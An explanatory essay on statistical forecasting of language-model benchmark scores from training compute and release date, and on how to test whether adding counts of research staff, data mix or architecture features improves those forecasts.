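# Predicting AI performance from factors other than compute, and whether counting research labour improves the forecast

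## How AI performance is predicted from compute and release date

Forecasts of AI performance estimate how well a system will do on a test before anyone has run the test, and often before anyone has built the system. Most statistical forecasts use the compute that trained a model and its release date. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). For the leading language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, it has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Epoch AI is a research organisation that collects data on AI systems, and its staff have done much of the work on these forecasts.

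Compute and release date leave out a lot that affects performance. Two developers can use the same amount of compute in the same month and release models of quite different quality, and the people who did the work may explain the difference. In *Some open questions of AI forecasting*, Jaime Sevilla (January 2024) asked which factors other than compute help to predict the performance of AI systems, and whether a model that included factors "other than model scale and date" could predict it better. He gave labour as an example, asking whether models of AI development that included it would have "significantly more predictive power" and how to measure it "in a way that accounts for seniority and talent". A plain headcount would give a new graduate and the inventor of a key method equal weight.

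Counting researchers improves a forecast of AI performance only if the count accounts for differences in performance that compute and release date do not. If the number of researchers rises in step with compute, counting them could add nothing to the forecast, even though researchers clearly matter to progress.

### From compute to a score

A language model is a large set of numbers, its parameters, which training adjusts using text. The text is split into tokens, pieces about the length of a short word. Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, so compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens. Llama 3.1-405B, an open model that Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

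Training compute, the main input to the forecast, is itself uncertain. Developers of closed models seldom publish the numbers needed to calculate it, so outsiders estimate it from details such as the number of chips and the length of the training run. Epoch AI estimates that the original GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a 90% interval from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵. Even for an open model, different methods can give different results. The estimate for Llama 3-70B is 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP when calculated from its tokens and 9.8 × 10²⁴ when calculated from its chip hours.

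Performance usually means a benchmark score, the share of a fixed set of questions that a model answers correctly. Analysts often correct this score for guessing. On a test with four options per question, guessing gets 25%, so a raw score of 70% is 45 points above chance out of a possible 75, a corrected score of 60%.

Scores cannot fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so a straight line fitted to them eventually predicts impossible values. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, most models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP do little better than chance. Above that, accuracy rises by about 12 percentage points with every tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, a line starting from Llama 3.1-405B's score of 51% would pass 100% after little more than four further tenfold increases.

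The usual remedy is the logit transformation, which stretches the ends of the scale:

logit(y) = ln( y / (1 − y) )

Here y is the score as a fraction, and y / (1 − y) is the odds of a right answer. A score of 50% has a logit of 0, 90% has 2.2 and 99% has 4.6, so the step from 90% to 99% is slightly larger in logits than the step from 50% to 90%. A straight line in logits is an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, in scores, which is steep in the middle and flat near the bottom and top.

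The baseline model then takes one line:

logit(score) = a + b · log(compute) + c · date

The constant a sets the general level of performance, b is the gain from a tenfold increase in compute (using base-10 logarithms), and c is the gain from releasing a model a year later with the same compute.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, fitted a version of this equation to the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. MMLU-Pro is a broad test of academic knowledge and reasoning. They replaced the continuous date with three periods and added a term for the developer. They estimated b, the slope on compute, at 0.79. At that slope, ten times the compute raises a model's score from 10% to 20%, from 50% to 69%, or from 90% to 95%.

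Economists would express the same slope as an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. The elasticity in this fit is about 0.34, so 1% more compute raises the odds of a right answer by about 0.34%.

### What the date term stands for

Newer models tend to perform better than older ones trained with the same compute. The standard explanation is that methods have improved, so developers need less compute to reach the same performance. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this gain in algorithmic efficiency. For example, if methods have become three times as efficient since 2024, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP today has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024 terms.

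The baseline formula treats a later release date as equivalent to more compute. The term c · date can move inside the logarithm, where it multiplies compute by 10^(c/b) for each year that passes. In the fit by Mertens and colleagues, models from the last period (July 2024 to March 2025) score 0.69 logits higher than those from the first (October 2022 to September 2023) at equal compute and for the same developer. With b = 0.79, this means that developers in the last period needed about 7.5 times less compute for a given score, since 10^(0.69/0.79) ≈ 7.5. But the coefficient for the middle period is 0.70, so the whole gain comes between the first two periods, and a constant yearly c is a simplification even over this short time.

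The best-known estimate of the yearly rate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They worked with loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token in a text, on 231 models from 2012 to 2023. Their starting point was an existing scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a model's loss to its size and data:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

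In the formula for loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. N and D are then adjusted upward by a fixed percentage for each year, as if newer models were larger and trained on more text than they really were. The percentage that best fits the data implies that the compute needed to reach a given loss halves about every eight months, a nearly threefold fall each year.

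The halving time is highly uncertain. The preprint gives a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months. The conference version by Ho and colleagues gives a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months, which is equivalent to a factor of between 64 and 1.5 a year. Compute and methods improved together over those years, so their contributions are hard to separate in the data.

Later estimates are mostly higher, but they have not converged. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2 to 6 times a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute, which combines gains in chips, spending and algorithms, grows about 10 times a year, and calls this figure conservative. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho surveyed the literature and found estimates for software alone ranging from 1.1 to 300 times a year. His own best guess is 10, with an 80% interval from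 2 to 50.

Part of the trouble is that c combines everything other than compute that improves models and grows over time, such as better algorithms, cleaner and more synthetic training data, and more practice at tuning models for tests. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares it to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that remains after economists have counted capital and labour. Research staff also grows over time, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites headcount growth of roughly 140% a year at AI laboratories since the release of ChatGPT. If a quantity grows at a constant rate, its logarithm follows a straight line over time, which a date term captures completely. The baseline therefore already includes the average growth of research labour. Adding a labour variable can improve the forecast only where labour departs from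 that common trend, because one developer has more people than another or because hiring speeds up or slows down.

The formula also gives every model from a given date the same percentage saving, whatever its size. Sevilla's 2024 list included a question about this assumption too, and later evidence is against it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the older LSTM. In those experiments, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. At 2023 compute levels, switching from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72% of the measured gains (on a logarithmic scale), and a better balance between parameters and data accounts for most of the rest.

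If that pattern holds at large scale, some of the steady progress measured by c comes from two old ideas helping more as compute rises, rather than from new ideas. However, the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the result for 2023 levels extrapolates over five further powers of ten. In practice, forecasts are most at risk for unusual models, such as a small model released late, because the formula will credit them with savings that may exist only for large models.

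### How well the baseline predicts

The formula that Ho and colleagues published in 2024 fits loss closely. They tried about 90 variants, testing each by leaving out one model at a time and predicting it from the others. The variant they chose had an R² of about 0.91 on the left-out models, meaning that it accounted for about 91% of the variation in their loss. Two features of the test inflate this figure. The models span more than eight orders of magnitude in compute, and almost any sensible curve will seem to fit well over so wide a range. The test can also use models from 2018 and 2020 to predict one from 2019, whereas a real forecast can use only earlier models.

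Benchmark scores are harder to predict. David Owen of Epoch AI made an early attempt in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), using sigmoid curves like those described above to extrapolate scores from the scale of models. He pointed out that forecasting is especially hard while models are still on the flat lower part of the sigmoid. Scores there hardly change with compute, so a forecaster has little evidence of when the steep part will begin.

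*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) showed that much of the error arises because model families differ widely in how much they gain from added compute. A family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer trained in much the same way, and the paper covers 77 public models from 21 families. Within a family, compute predicts capability very well. The R² between the logarithm of compute and a general capability score, based on eight standard benchmarks, was above 0.9. But ten times the compute raised that score by 0.52 in Meta's Llama 2 family and by 0.13 in its older OPT family.

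A single curve through all families therefore predicts performance poorly. For each of four tasks that earlier researchers had thought unpredictable, Ruan and colleagues fitted two sigmoids to the smaller models' results, one using training compute as the input and the other using the models' scores on other benchmarks. They then used each curve to predict the larger models' results. The table gives the typical error on the larger models, calculated as the square root of the mean squared error they report.

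| Task | Predicted from training compute | Predicted from other benchmark scores |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 points | 6 points |
| Questions in Persian | 14 points | 6 points |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 points | 11 points |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 points | 10 points |

The right-hand column gives an idea of how much forecasts could improve, but forecasters cannot use it for a model that does not exist yet, because the model must first be built and run on the other benchmarks. On multiplication, knowing how capable the model turned out to be removes more than two thirds of the typical error, and facts about the developer, the data or the staff might provide some of that knowledge beforehand. The compute curves had no date term, so the full baseline would probably have done somewhat better than the left-hand column.

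Mertens and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts the MMLU-Pro scores of the 809 models from compute, release period and developer. Compute accounts for 32% of the variation in scores, and 47% remains unexplained by the three factors together. The part of a model's score that the formula does not explain is called its residual. Among the ten major developers, a model at the 90th percentile of the residuals uses compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th percentile. This means that when the formula predicts a score of 50%, the middle 80% of models score roughly between 35% and 65%.

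GPT-4.5, the top scorer in the data, reached 85%. If it had used its compute as efficiently, relative to the formula, as Llama 2 70B did in 2023, it would have reached about 95%. However, the compute figure for GPT-4.5 is an outside estimate and could be far off.

I would not read the whole 47% as room for better predictors, because most of the 809 models are fine-tuned variants (trained a little further) of 211 base models. Each variant is assigned the compute figure of its base, so compute cannot explain differences among variants of the same base. Some of those differences will reflect skill and effort, and some will be noise from hobbyists' experiments. When the sample is limited to the 122 models from major developers, compute explains 45% of the variation and the unexplained share falls to 36%. The slope, b, also depends on the sample. Among the major developers' models, it is 1.10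 for those below the median compute and 0.47 for those above it, so a forecaster who estimates b from small models will overestimate the performance of large ones.

Individual models show the same scatter. In Epoch AI's tests on GPQA Diamond, DBRX, which Databricks released in March 2024 after training it with 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, scored 30%. DeepSeek-V2 came out six weeks later with less than half the compute and scored 42%. Neither compute nor release date can explain that gap, since the model with less compute scored higher and six weeks is too short. On MATH Level 5, a set of competition problems, scores rise faster with compute, by about 17 points per tenfold increase, but the trend is even noisier, according to Epoch AI's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*.

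The performance of the best models at a given level of compute is easier to predict than the average. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) fitted a sigmoid curve for each of six benchmarks so that 98% of models at any level of compute should score below it. They fitted the curves on models from one period and tested them on models from the next. Although the curves did not account for release date, the share of new models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the target on four of the six benchmarks. On competition mathematics, new models repeatedly scored above the curve.

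The test was mild, since each new period lasted three months and the compute stayed within the range already seen. Even a good predictor's gain can look modest. Compared with a flat ceiling that ignores compute, the sigmoid cut the average coverage error on new models from 3.6 to 2.2 percentage points and reduced the penalty used to score such curves by about a fifth.

### Fits to the Epoch Capabilities Index

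Within a year or two of a benchmark's release, the best models score near the top and the benchmark no longer tells them apart. The Epoch Capabilities Index is meant to avoid this problem by putting many benchmarks on one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, which resembles the way examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model gets a capability C, each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope α, and the predicted score is the sigmoid of α(C − D). A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should therefore score 50% on it. The fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The public index has the same form on a scale that is easier to read, on which Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

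Capability on this scale rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, so the baseline formula applies without the logit: C = k · ln(compute) + b, where b is now the quality of algorithms and data and rises over time. To separate the effect of compute from that of release date, Ho and colleagues estimated k within three Llama families, each of which Meta trained with a single recipe. The average k was 0.168. At the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year, which means the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold each year, since exp(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6. Taken separately, the three families are consistent with anything from no improvement to a 50-fold yearly fall.

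The same numbers can be used to split the frontier's progress of 0.55 units a year between compute and b. Fivefold growth in compute contributes 0.168 × ln 5, or about 0.27, and b contributes 0.30. By this estimate, more than half of the forecast's upward slope comes from b, which nobody has explained. The split also depends on a value of k taken from twelve models by one company.

The rate of progress captured by the date term has also changed. In September 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Ho and colleagues found that a trend line drawn just before then would have underestimated the following year's progress. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier of the index has advanced by 14 points a year since those releases, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning, while it still describes the growth of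 training compute since 2020 with a single rate of five times a year. A formula with a constant c could not have predicted this acceleration. Checking whether a count of researchers could have predicted it is a fair test of Sevilla's idea, and a harder one than explaining scores after the fact.

Such a test lacks compute data for many of the models that matter most. Epoch AI had no compute estimate for o1, one of the first reasoning models, and left it out of its benchmark trends along with many of the other top performers. In a discussion of the index, Epoch AI's staff say compute figures are much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones. The baseline is therefore best known for open models and older closed models, and any variable added to it will have to be tested mainly on those.

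## How to tell whether an added variable improves a forecast

Adding research labour to the baseline model makes the formula one term longer:

logit(score) = a + b · log(compute) + c · date + d · log(labour)

Labour is a count of the people who worked on a model, and d is the gain from having more of them at the same compute and date. The claim that labour matters for AI performance may mean that extra researchers cause progress, that the estimate of d is too far from zero to be luck, or that the formula with labour predicts new models better than the baseline does. Each claim needs its own test because one can be true when another is false. *To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2010) describes how often researchers confuse them. Its examples include articles in ecology and economics that judged a formula's predictive power by how well it fitted the same data used to build it.

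### Cause, significance and prediction

A causal claim is about what would happen if the number of researchers changed and everything else stayed the same. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) make such a claim in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, where they argue that AI progress would probably slow dramatically with a tenth as many human researchers. The ideal test would assign staff to projects at random. AI companies are unlikely to allow that, so an economist would look for hiring changes caused by something unrelated to a company's prospects, such as a new visa rule, and check whether performance changed afterwards.

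Statistical significance is easier to test. The baseline is nested in the longer formula, meaning that it is the longer formula with d set to zero, so the longer formula can never fit the same models worse. The analyst therefore tests whether the improvement in fit is larger than a useless variable would produce by chance. To do this, the analyst divides the estimate of d by its standard error. If labour had no effect, this ratio would fall outside the range from about −2 to 2 only 5% of the time.

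Partial R² measures the size of the improvement. It is the share of the baseline's squared error that the added variable removes:

partial R² = (baseline error − longer formula's error) / baseline error

In the fit to the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models, compute, release period and developer left 47% of the variation unexplained. If adding labour to those three gave it a partial R² of 0.08, it would account for 8% of that 47%, or just under 4% of the total variation. The typical error would fall by only 4%, because it is proportional to the square root of the unexplained variation.

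Even a negligible effect becomes statistically significant with enough models. When there are few models, the coefficients that pass a significance test tend to be too large because, as *Variable selection for causal inference, prediction, and descriptive research* explains, a variable is more likely to pass when chance has inflated its coefficient. Trying many variables makes this worse. An analyst who tests ten useless measures of labour, all unrelated to one another, has a 40% chance that at least one will pass at the 5% level.

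To test the predictive claim, the analyst fits both formulas to some models and compares their errors on others. This is the held-out error, and a variable that truly causes progress can raise it. The expected squared error of a prediction has three parts:

expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is what no formula could predict. Leaving out a variable that matters adds bias. Including it adds variance, because the analyst must estimate one more number from the same data, and a chance error in d distorts every forecast. Shmueli gives the condition under which the shorter formula predicts better even though the longer one is correct. For a single added variable and n models, it works out as:

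n · R² / (1 − R²) < 1

Here R² is the partial R² that the variable would have in unlimited data. For example, if labour's partial R² were 0.02, leaving labour out would give better predictions on average until the sample reached about 50 models. The shorter formula tends to predict better when the data are noisy, the effect is small, the predictors are highly correlated or the sample is small.

A variable that carries real information can also fail to improve a forecast if the formula's other variables already reflect that information. Between 2006 and 2009, Netflix ran a contest to predict how its users would rate films. One of the leading teams added details such as each film's actors and director. As Shmueli recounts, the team was sure that these details carried "a significant signal", but they did not improve the accuracy of its well-tuned models, presumably because users' past ratings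 already reflected them. Counting research labour could likewise fail to improve the forecast if compute and release date already reflect it.

### Choosing which models to hold out

*Developing clinical prediction models* also suggests judging a single predictor in medicine by fitting a formula with and without it and comparing the results. This comparison slightly favours the shorter formula. Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, point out that if the added variable has no effect, the longer formula should have the higher held-out error, because it includes an estimate of a number whose true value is zero. Equal held-out errors are therefore weak evidence that research labour has an effect.

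Their correction subtracts the average squared gap between the two formulas' forecasts from the longer formula's error, then tests whether the result is below the baseline's error. A variable that passes contains predictive information. But with few models, a forecaster may still do better without it, because the correction removes error that remains in real forecasts.

Small test sets can also mislead. Ho and colleagues tried to predict models' time horizons (the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate) from their benchmark scores. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. Their combined capability score gave an R² of 0.85. FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, gave 0.97, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon, and a sample that small can easily produce a high correlation.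 SWE-Bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark, gave a negative R², meaning its predictions were worse than guessing the average for every model.

The choice of held-out models determines what the test measures. In tenfold cross-validation, the analyst splits the models at random into ten groups and predicts each group from the other nine. This uses scarce data well, but it puts closely related models on both sides of the split. Most of the 809 models mentioned above are fine-tuned variants, so a random split tests many of them with a formula already fitted to their close relatives. Labour makes the problem worse because all of a developer's models from the same year may share one staff count. If one developer with strong models happens to have a large staff, it can produce a positive d almost alone, and cross-validation with random groups will seem to confirm the result.

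Holding out whole developers removes this flaw. The test then measures whether staff numbers help to predict the performance of models from a company whose data were not used to fit the formula. Epoch AI ran a similar check on a method for estimating compute from benchmark scores, holding out the entire Llama 3 family as well as single models. With the family held out, the estimates for its three models were off by factors of 2.1, 3.2 and 1.2.

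Holding out the newest models comes closest to real forecasting. It also tests whether a relationship still holds, which is a concern for labour because AI systems now do part of the research. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic figures that put the share of its research and development done by AI under only broad human supervision at 1% in March 2026 and 26% in August. A value of d estimated from earlier models may no longer hold after that change, and cross-validation on those models would not reveal the problem.

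Analysts also have to decide how large an improvement justifies adding a variable. In a study of compute trends, Epoch AI first scored formulas using a measure that penalises extra parameters. If the scores were close, it compared the formulas' squared errors in cross-validation, and if those differed by less than 5%, it chose the formula with the fewest parameters. That 5% threshold would exclude a labour variable that cut cross-validated squared error by only 2%.

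### Why labour, compute and date are hard to separate

Suppose that research labour grew at a perfectly steady rate, so that log(labour) = h + g · date. The date and labour terms of the longer formula then combine:

c · date + d · (h + g · date) = (c + d · g) · date + a constant

The data determine only the sum c + d · g. Labour could account for all of the yearly gain or none of it, and the fit and the forecasts would be identical. Real growth has been fast and sustained, though not perfectly steady. Staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year over 2023–2025, according to figures in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

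The forecasts differ only when labour departs from its trend. Suppose that scores rise by 0.5 logits a year at constant compute, and that growth in labour causes half of this rise. If hiring stops, the baseline still predicts a gain of 1 logit over two years, which would raise a score from 50% to 73%. A formula that includes labour, with the right value of d, predicts a gain of 0.5 logits, which would raise the score to 62%. But the forecaster can't estimate d from the years of steady growth, and would have to use something else, such as differences between developers at the same date.

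In practice the correlation is high rather than perfect. The usual measure of the damage is the variance inflation factor, the subject of O'Brien (2007), in *A Caution Regarding Rules of Thumb for Variance Inflation Factors*:

VIF = 1 / (1 − r²)

Here r is the correlation between log labour and its best prediction from compute and date. The standard error of d is multiplied by the square root of the factor. The last column below shows the effect on an estimate that would be four standard errors from zero if labour were unrelated to the other inputs.

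| r (illustrative) | VIF | Standard error multiplied by | Standard errors from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 4.0 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 3.2 | 1.2 |

O'Brien argues that variance inflation factors of 10, 20 or even 40 do not by themselves discredit a regression, because a large sample or a strong effect can make up for them. Many textbooks, by contrast, treat a factor above 10 as a sign of serious trouble. A high factor makes an insignificant d weak evidence that labour has no effect, but it is not a reason to drop labour.

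Statisticians call this overlap between predictors collinearity, and it does much less harm to prediction. Shmueli quotes a forecasting textbook as saying that it does not affect a model's ability to predict at all. That holds as long as the predictors keep moving together, but a forecaster who adds labour to anticipate a slowdown in hiring needs the model to work when they stop doing so.

One way to separate the effects of compute and labour is to compare models that differ only in compute, as Ho and colleagues did with the Llama families. Staff and date hardly vary within a family, so an analyst could use one to estimate the slope of performance against compute, subtract the effect of compute, and then test whether labour explains what is left. Any error in the slope would change how much progress is left to explain. The slope from Llama 2 implies that frontier models became about 4 times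 as compute-efficient each year, while the slope from Llama 3.1 implies about 20 times. This method also doesn't separate the effect of labour from that of date. Comparing developers at a single date would hold date fixed, but compute would then vary with labour again, since companies with more researchers usually have more chips.

If the baseline formula is wrong, labour can appear to have an effect when it has none. The experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggest that some methods save more compute at larger scale, which the baseline formula leaves out. Any variable that rises with compute, including a staff count, will then seem to explain part of the baseline's error.

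### How many models a test needs

The power of a test is its chance of detecting an effect that is really there, and researchers often aim for 80%. The required sample follows from the ratio of d to its standard error. With n models, this ratio is on average about √(n · R² / (1 − R²)), where R² is again the true partial R². To exceed 1.96, the threshold for the 5% level, four times out of five, its average must be 0.84 higher, at 2.80. Squaring 2.80 and solving for n gives:

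n ≈ 7.85 · (1 − R²) / R²

The table applies the formula to three illustrative effects.

| True partial R² | Fall in typical error | Models needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1% | about 385 |
| 0.08 | 4% | about 90 |
| 0.19 | 10% | about 35 |

With good data, a test on a few dozen models would detect an improvement large enough for forecasters to notice. If a test on 100 models found no improvement, that would be evidence against a large gain from counting research labour, but it would not rule out a small one.

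These figures already allow for collinearity, because partial R² measures only what labour adds to compute and date. If labour would have a partial R² of 0.31 when uncorrelated with those two inputs, a correlation of 0.9 with them lowers it to 0.08 and raises the required sample from about 20 models to about 90.

Few frontier models have compute estimates precise enough for such a test. In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed had used at least 10²⁵ FLOP, but rated only nine of the compute estimates as high-precision. None of the nine models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and one, Llama 4 Behemoth, was still in training. The list must be longer now, as Epoch AI has projected around 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, but disclosure has worsened. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the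 parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times of several of their largest models.

A looser definition of the frontier gives a larger sample. For its study of compute trends, Epoch AI took the ten largest models at each date, separately for China and the rest of the world, which gave it 109 language and multimodal models since 2018. That would be enough to detect a partial R² of 0.08 if every model also had a reliable labour figure. Requiring more data about each model shrinks the sample. Epoch AI had only 38 models when it needed the training times of large language models released after 2020.

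Models from one developer are not independent evidence either. Suppose a sample has five models from each of 20 developers, each developer has one staff count, and the residuals of any two models from the same developer have a correlation of 0.5. The 100 models then give about as much information about d as 100 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 33, independent models.

### Errors in the data

Staff counts are rough, and random error in a predictor shrinks its estimated effect. The shrinkage is greater when the predictor overlaps with others. Suppose the error adds a tenth to the variance of log labour. If labour were unrelated to compute and date, the estimate of d would shrink by about 9%. But d is estimated only from the part of labour that compute and date do not predict, and all of the error falls in that part. If r = 0.9 for the true staff numbers, that part is 19% of the true variance and the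 error adds another 10%, so the estimate shrinks by about a third. If r = 0.95, it shrinks by about half.

Labour's coefficient moves towards zero in this way when labour is the only input with errors, but compute figures have errors too. Epoch AI labels a compute estimate "Confident" if it should be right to within a factor of 3, "Likely" for a factor of 10 and "Speculative" for a factor of 30. Errors in compute can push labour's coefficient up, because a company's staff numbers also roughly indicate how much compute it actually used.

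Errors in compute figures can make labour appear to matter when it has no effect. In that case, leaving date aside, if staff counts are exact, their correlation with true compute is 0.9, and error adds a tenth to the variance of log compute, the regression will give labour about 31% of the effect that belongs to compute (with both measured in standard deviations). That much error is realistic. For models whose compute has a standard deviation of one power of ten, it means being off by a factor of about two. If the compute figures for new models are equally rough, adding labour will improve the predictions even though it has no effect. When staff counts also contain errors, the two sources of error bias d in opposite directions, so d may be too high or too low.

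Some compute figures can bias a test of labour because they were estimated from the scores that the formula is supposed to predict. Epoch AI estimated training compute from benchmark results for several closed models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The method is reasonable for finding out roughly how large a model is, and when Epoch AI checked it on models with known compute, the average error was a factor of 2.2. But when a team gets an unusually good model out of little compute, the method overestimates the compute and so hides the efficiency that a labour variable should explain. For DeepSeek-V2, which did very well for its size, the method gave 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴. A test of labour should leave such estimates out, even though that removes many of the leading models.

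### Reverse causation and the need to forecast labour

Successful AI companies attract revenue, investors and applicants, so they hire more people. This alone can produce a correlation between staff and performance. Counting staff before training starts prevents a model's success from affecting its own staff count, but the company may have grown because its earlier models were good, and whatever made them good may also improve the new one.

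This matters far more for the causal claim than for the forecast. In a study of 461 eBay coin auctions that Shmueli describes, economists who wanted to explain the final price left out the number of bidders, because that number depends on the bidders' own choices. But the number of bidders so far is useful for predicting the price while an auction is still running. Similarly, a staff count that only reflects past success could still improve a forecast. The forecaster should then check whether the score of the developer's previous model improves it more, since that score measures past success directly.

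A forecaster also needs the predictor's value in advance. Shmueli gives the example of airfares, which depend on the price of oil. A formula linking the two may explain past fares well, but a forecaster would need next year's oil price to predict next year's fares with it. Release date doesn't have to be predicted, because the forecaster chooses it. Compute already has to be forecast, and adding labour would mean forecasting that too.

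Current staff numbers are enough if hiring takes long enough to affect released models. Otherwise the forecaster has to predict labour more accurately than compute and date already do. Including labour reduces the mean squared error of the performance forecast by d² · s² if labour is known exactly, where s² is the variance of the part of labour that compute and date do not predict. If labour has to be predicted, with a mean squared error of v, the reduction falls to d² · (s² − v). At r = 0.9, s is about 44% of labour's standard deviation, so including predicted labour makes the performance forecast worse if the prediction's typical error is larger than that.

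## What data, design and training choices add to the prediction

Most attempts to improve on the baseline have used facts about the model itself rather than a count of the researchers behind it. These facts include the text the model learned from, its internal design and what its developer did after the main training run. They affect the score more directly than labour does, so their relationship to it should be easier to detect. The results of these attempts also give some idea of how much any added variable can improve the prediction.

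### A test on 92 open models

In the most direct test, *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) measured how much better they could predict benchmark scores by using more than the number of parameters and training tokens. They studied 92 open language models from 2019 to 2024, with between 11 million and 110 billion parameters. All are base models, which have been through pre-training (the main phase, in which a model learns to predict text) but no later refinement.

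Liu and colleagues took each model's architecture, such as network width and the method of encoding word order, from developers' documentation. The documentation also gave the shares of training text that came from the web, code, books, reference works and academic writing. Many developers leave out that breakdown, so the researchers also had each model write 5,000 to 10,000 passages from an empty prompt and used GPT-4o mini to sort them by type. When they checked this method on models with public training text, the share of web-like passages correlated strongly with the true share (0.92), but the share of book-like passages correlated only weakly (0.37).

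They used XGBoost, which builds a series of small decision trees, to make predictions from the features. One tree might split models by whether they have more than 7 billion parameters and then by whether code makes up over a fifth of their training text. Each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. To choose the features, they started with parameters and tokens and kept adding whichever feature lowered the error most, until none helped. The table gives the average absolute error in threefold cross-validation, in percentage points.

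| Benchmark | Log-linear formula, size and tokens | Trees, size and tokens | Trees, with added features | Error removed by the features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lambada (last word of a passage) | 9.6 | 9.5 | 6.9 | 28% |
| HellaSwag (most plausible ending) | 4.3 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 19% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 3.4 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 17% |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 4.9 | 4.4 | 3.7 | 16% |
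| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 11.0 | 6.0 | 5.1 | 16% |
| HumanEval (writing code) | 8.6 | 8.1 | 6.9 | 14% |
| MMLU (academic knowledge), no worked examples | 9.1 | 4.8 | 4.1 | 14% |
| MMLU, five worked examples | 8.4 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 11% |
| Winogrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 4.0 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 9% |

The features reduced the error by between 3% and 16% on four further benchmarks, which grade the probabilities a model gives to each answer. The median reduction over all 13 tests is 14%. If the typical error fell by the same proportion, the partial R² would be about 0.26, which is large enough to detect with a few dozen models. The absolute gain is less than one percentage point on most of the tests in the table.

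On some tests, the choice of prediction method mattered more than the added features. On MMLU without worked examples, switching from the log-linear formula to a tree-based model with the same two inputs nearly halved the error. Adding the features then removed 14% of the remaining error. A forecaster whose formula fits poorly should therefore check whether it has the right shape before looking for missing variables.

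The search chose the share of code in the training text for 7 of the 13 tests, more often than any other feature. Models trained on a larger share of code tended to score better on HumanEval but, above roughly 20–25% code, worse on tests of ordinary language. The 28% improvement in predicting Lambada scores came from two features, the share of code and whether parts of the network run in parallel. But the sample includes several models specialised for code, such as Salesforce's CodeGen models, and five small models that Liu and colleagues trained with between 0 and 100% code. The share of code would explain less among general-purpose models because it varies less between them.

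To check whether code itself made the difference, Liu and colleagues trained 460-million-parameter models on several mixtures. Raising the share of code from 10% to 20% cut the loss on HumanEval solutions from 1.53 to 1.35, and a further increase to 30% cut it only to 1.33. Over the same range, the loss on Lambada, which measures ordinary language, rose from 3.41 to 3.43. Both changes matched the direction the trees predicted, though the increase on Lambada was tiny.

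Architecture added less to the prediction. Liu and colleagues adjusted for model size, token count and the tendency of noisy results to look large. After these adjustments, models with rotary position encoding, which represents word order, scored 1.5 points higher than the rest. Models with RMSNorm, a simple method of keeping the network's internal values in range, scored 2.3 points higher.

### Reasons to discount the improvement

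The comparison left out release date, which the baseline includes. Architectural choices change over time, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, so a feature such as RMSNorm partly indicates when a model was built. Some of the improvement would probably disappear if both sets of trees also used release date.

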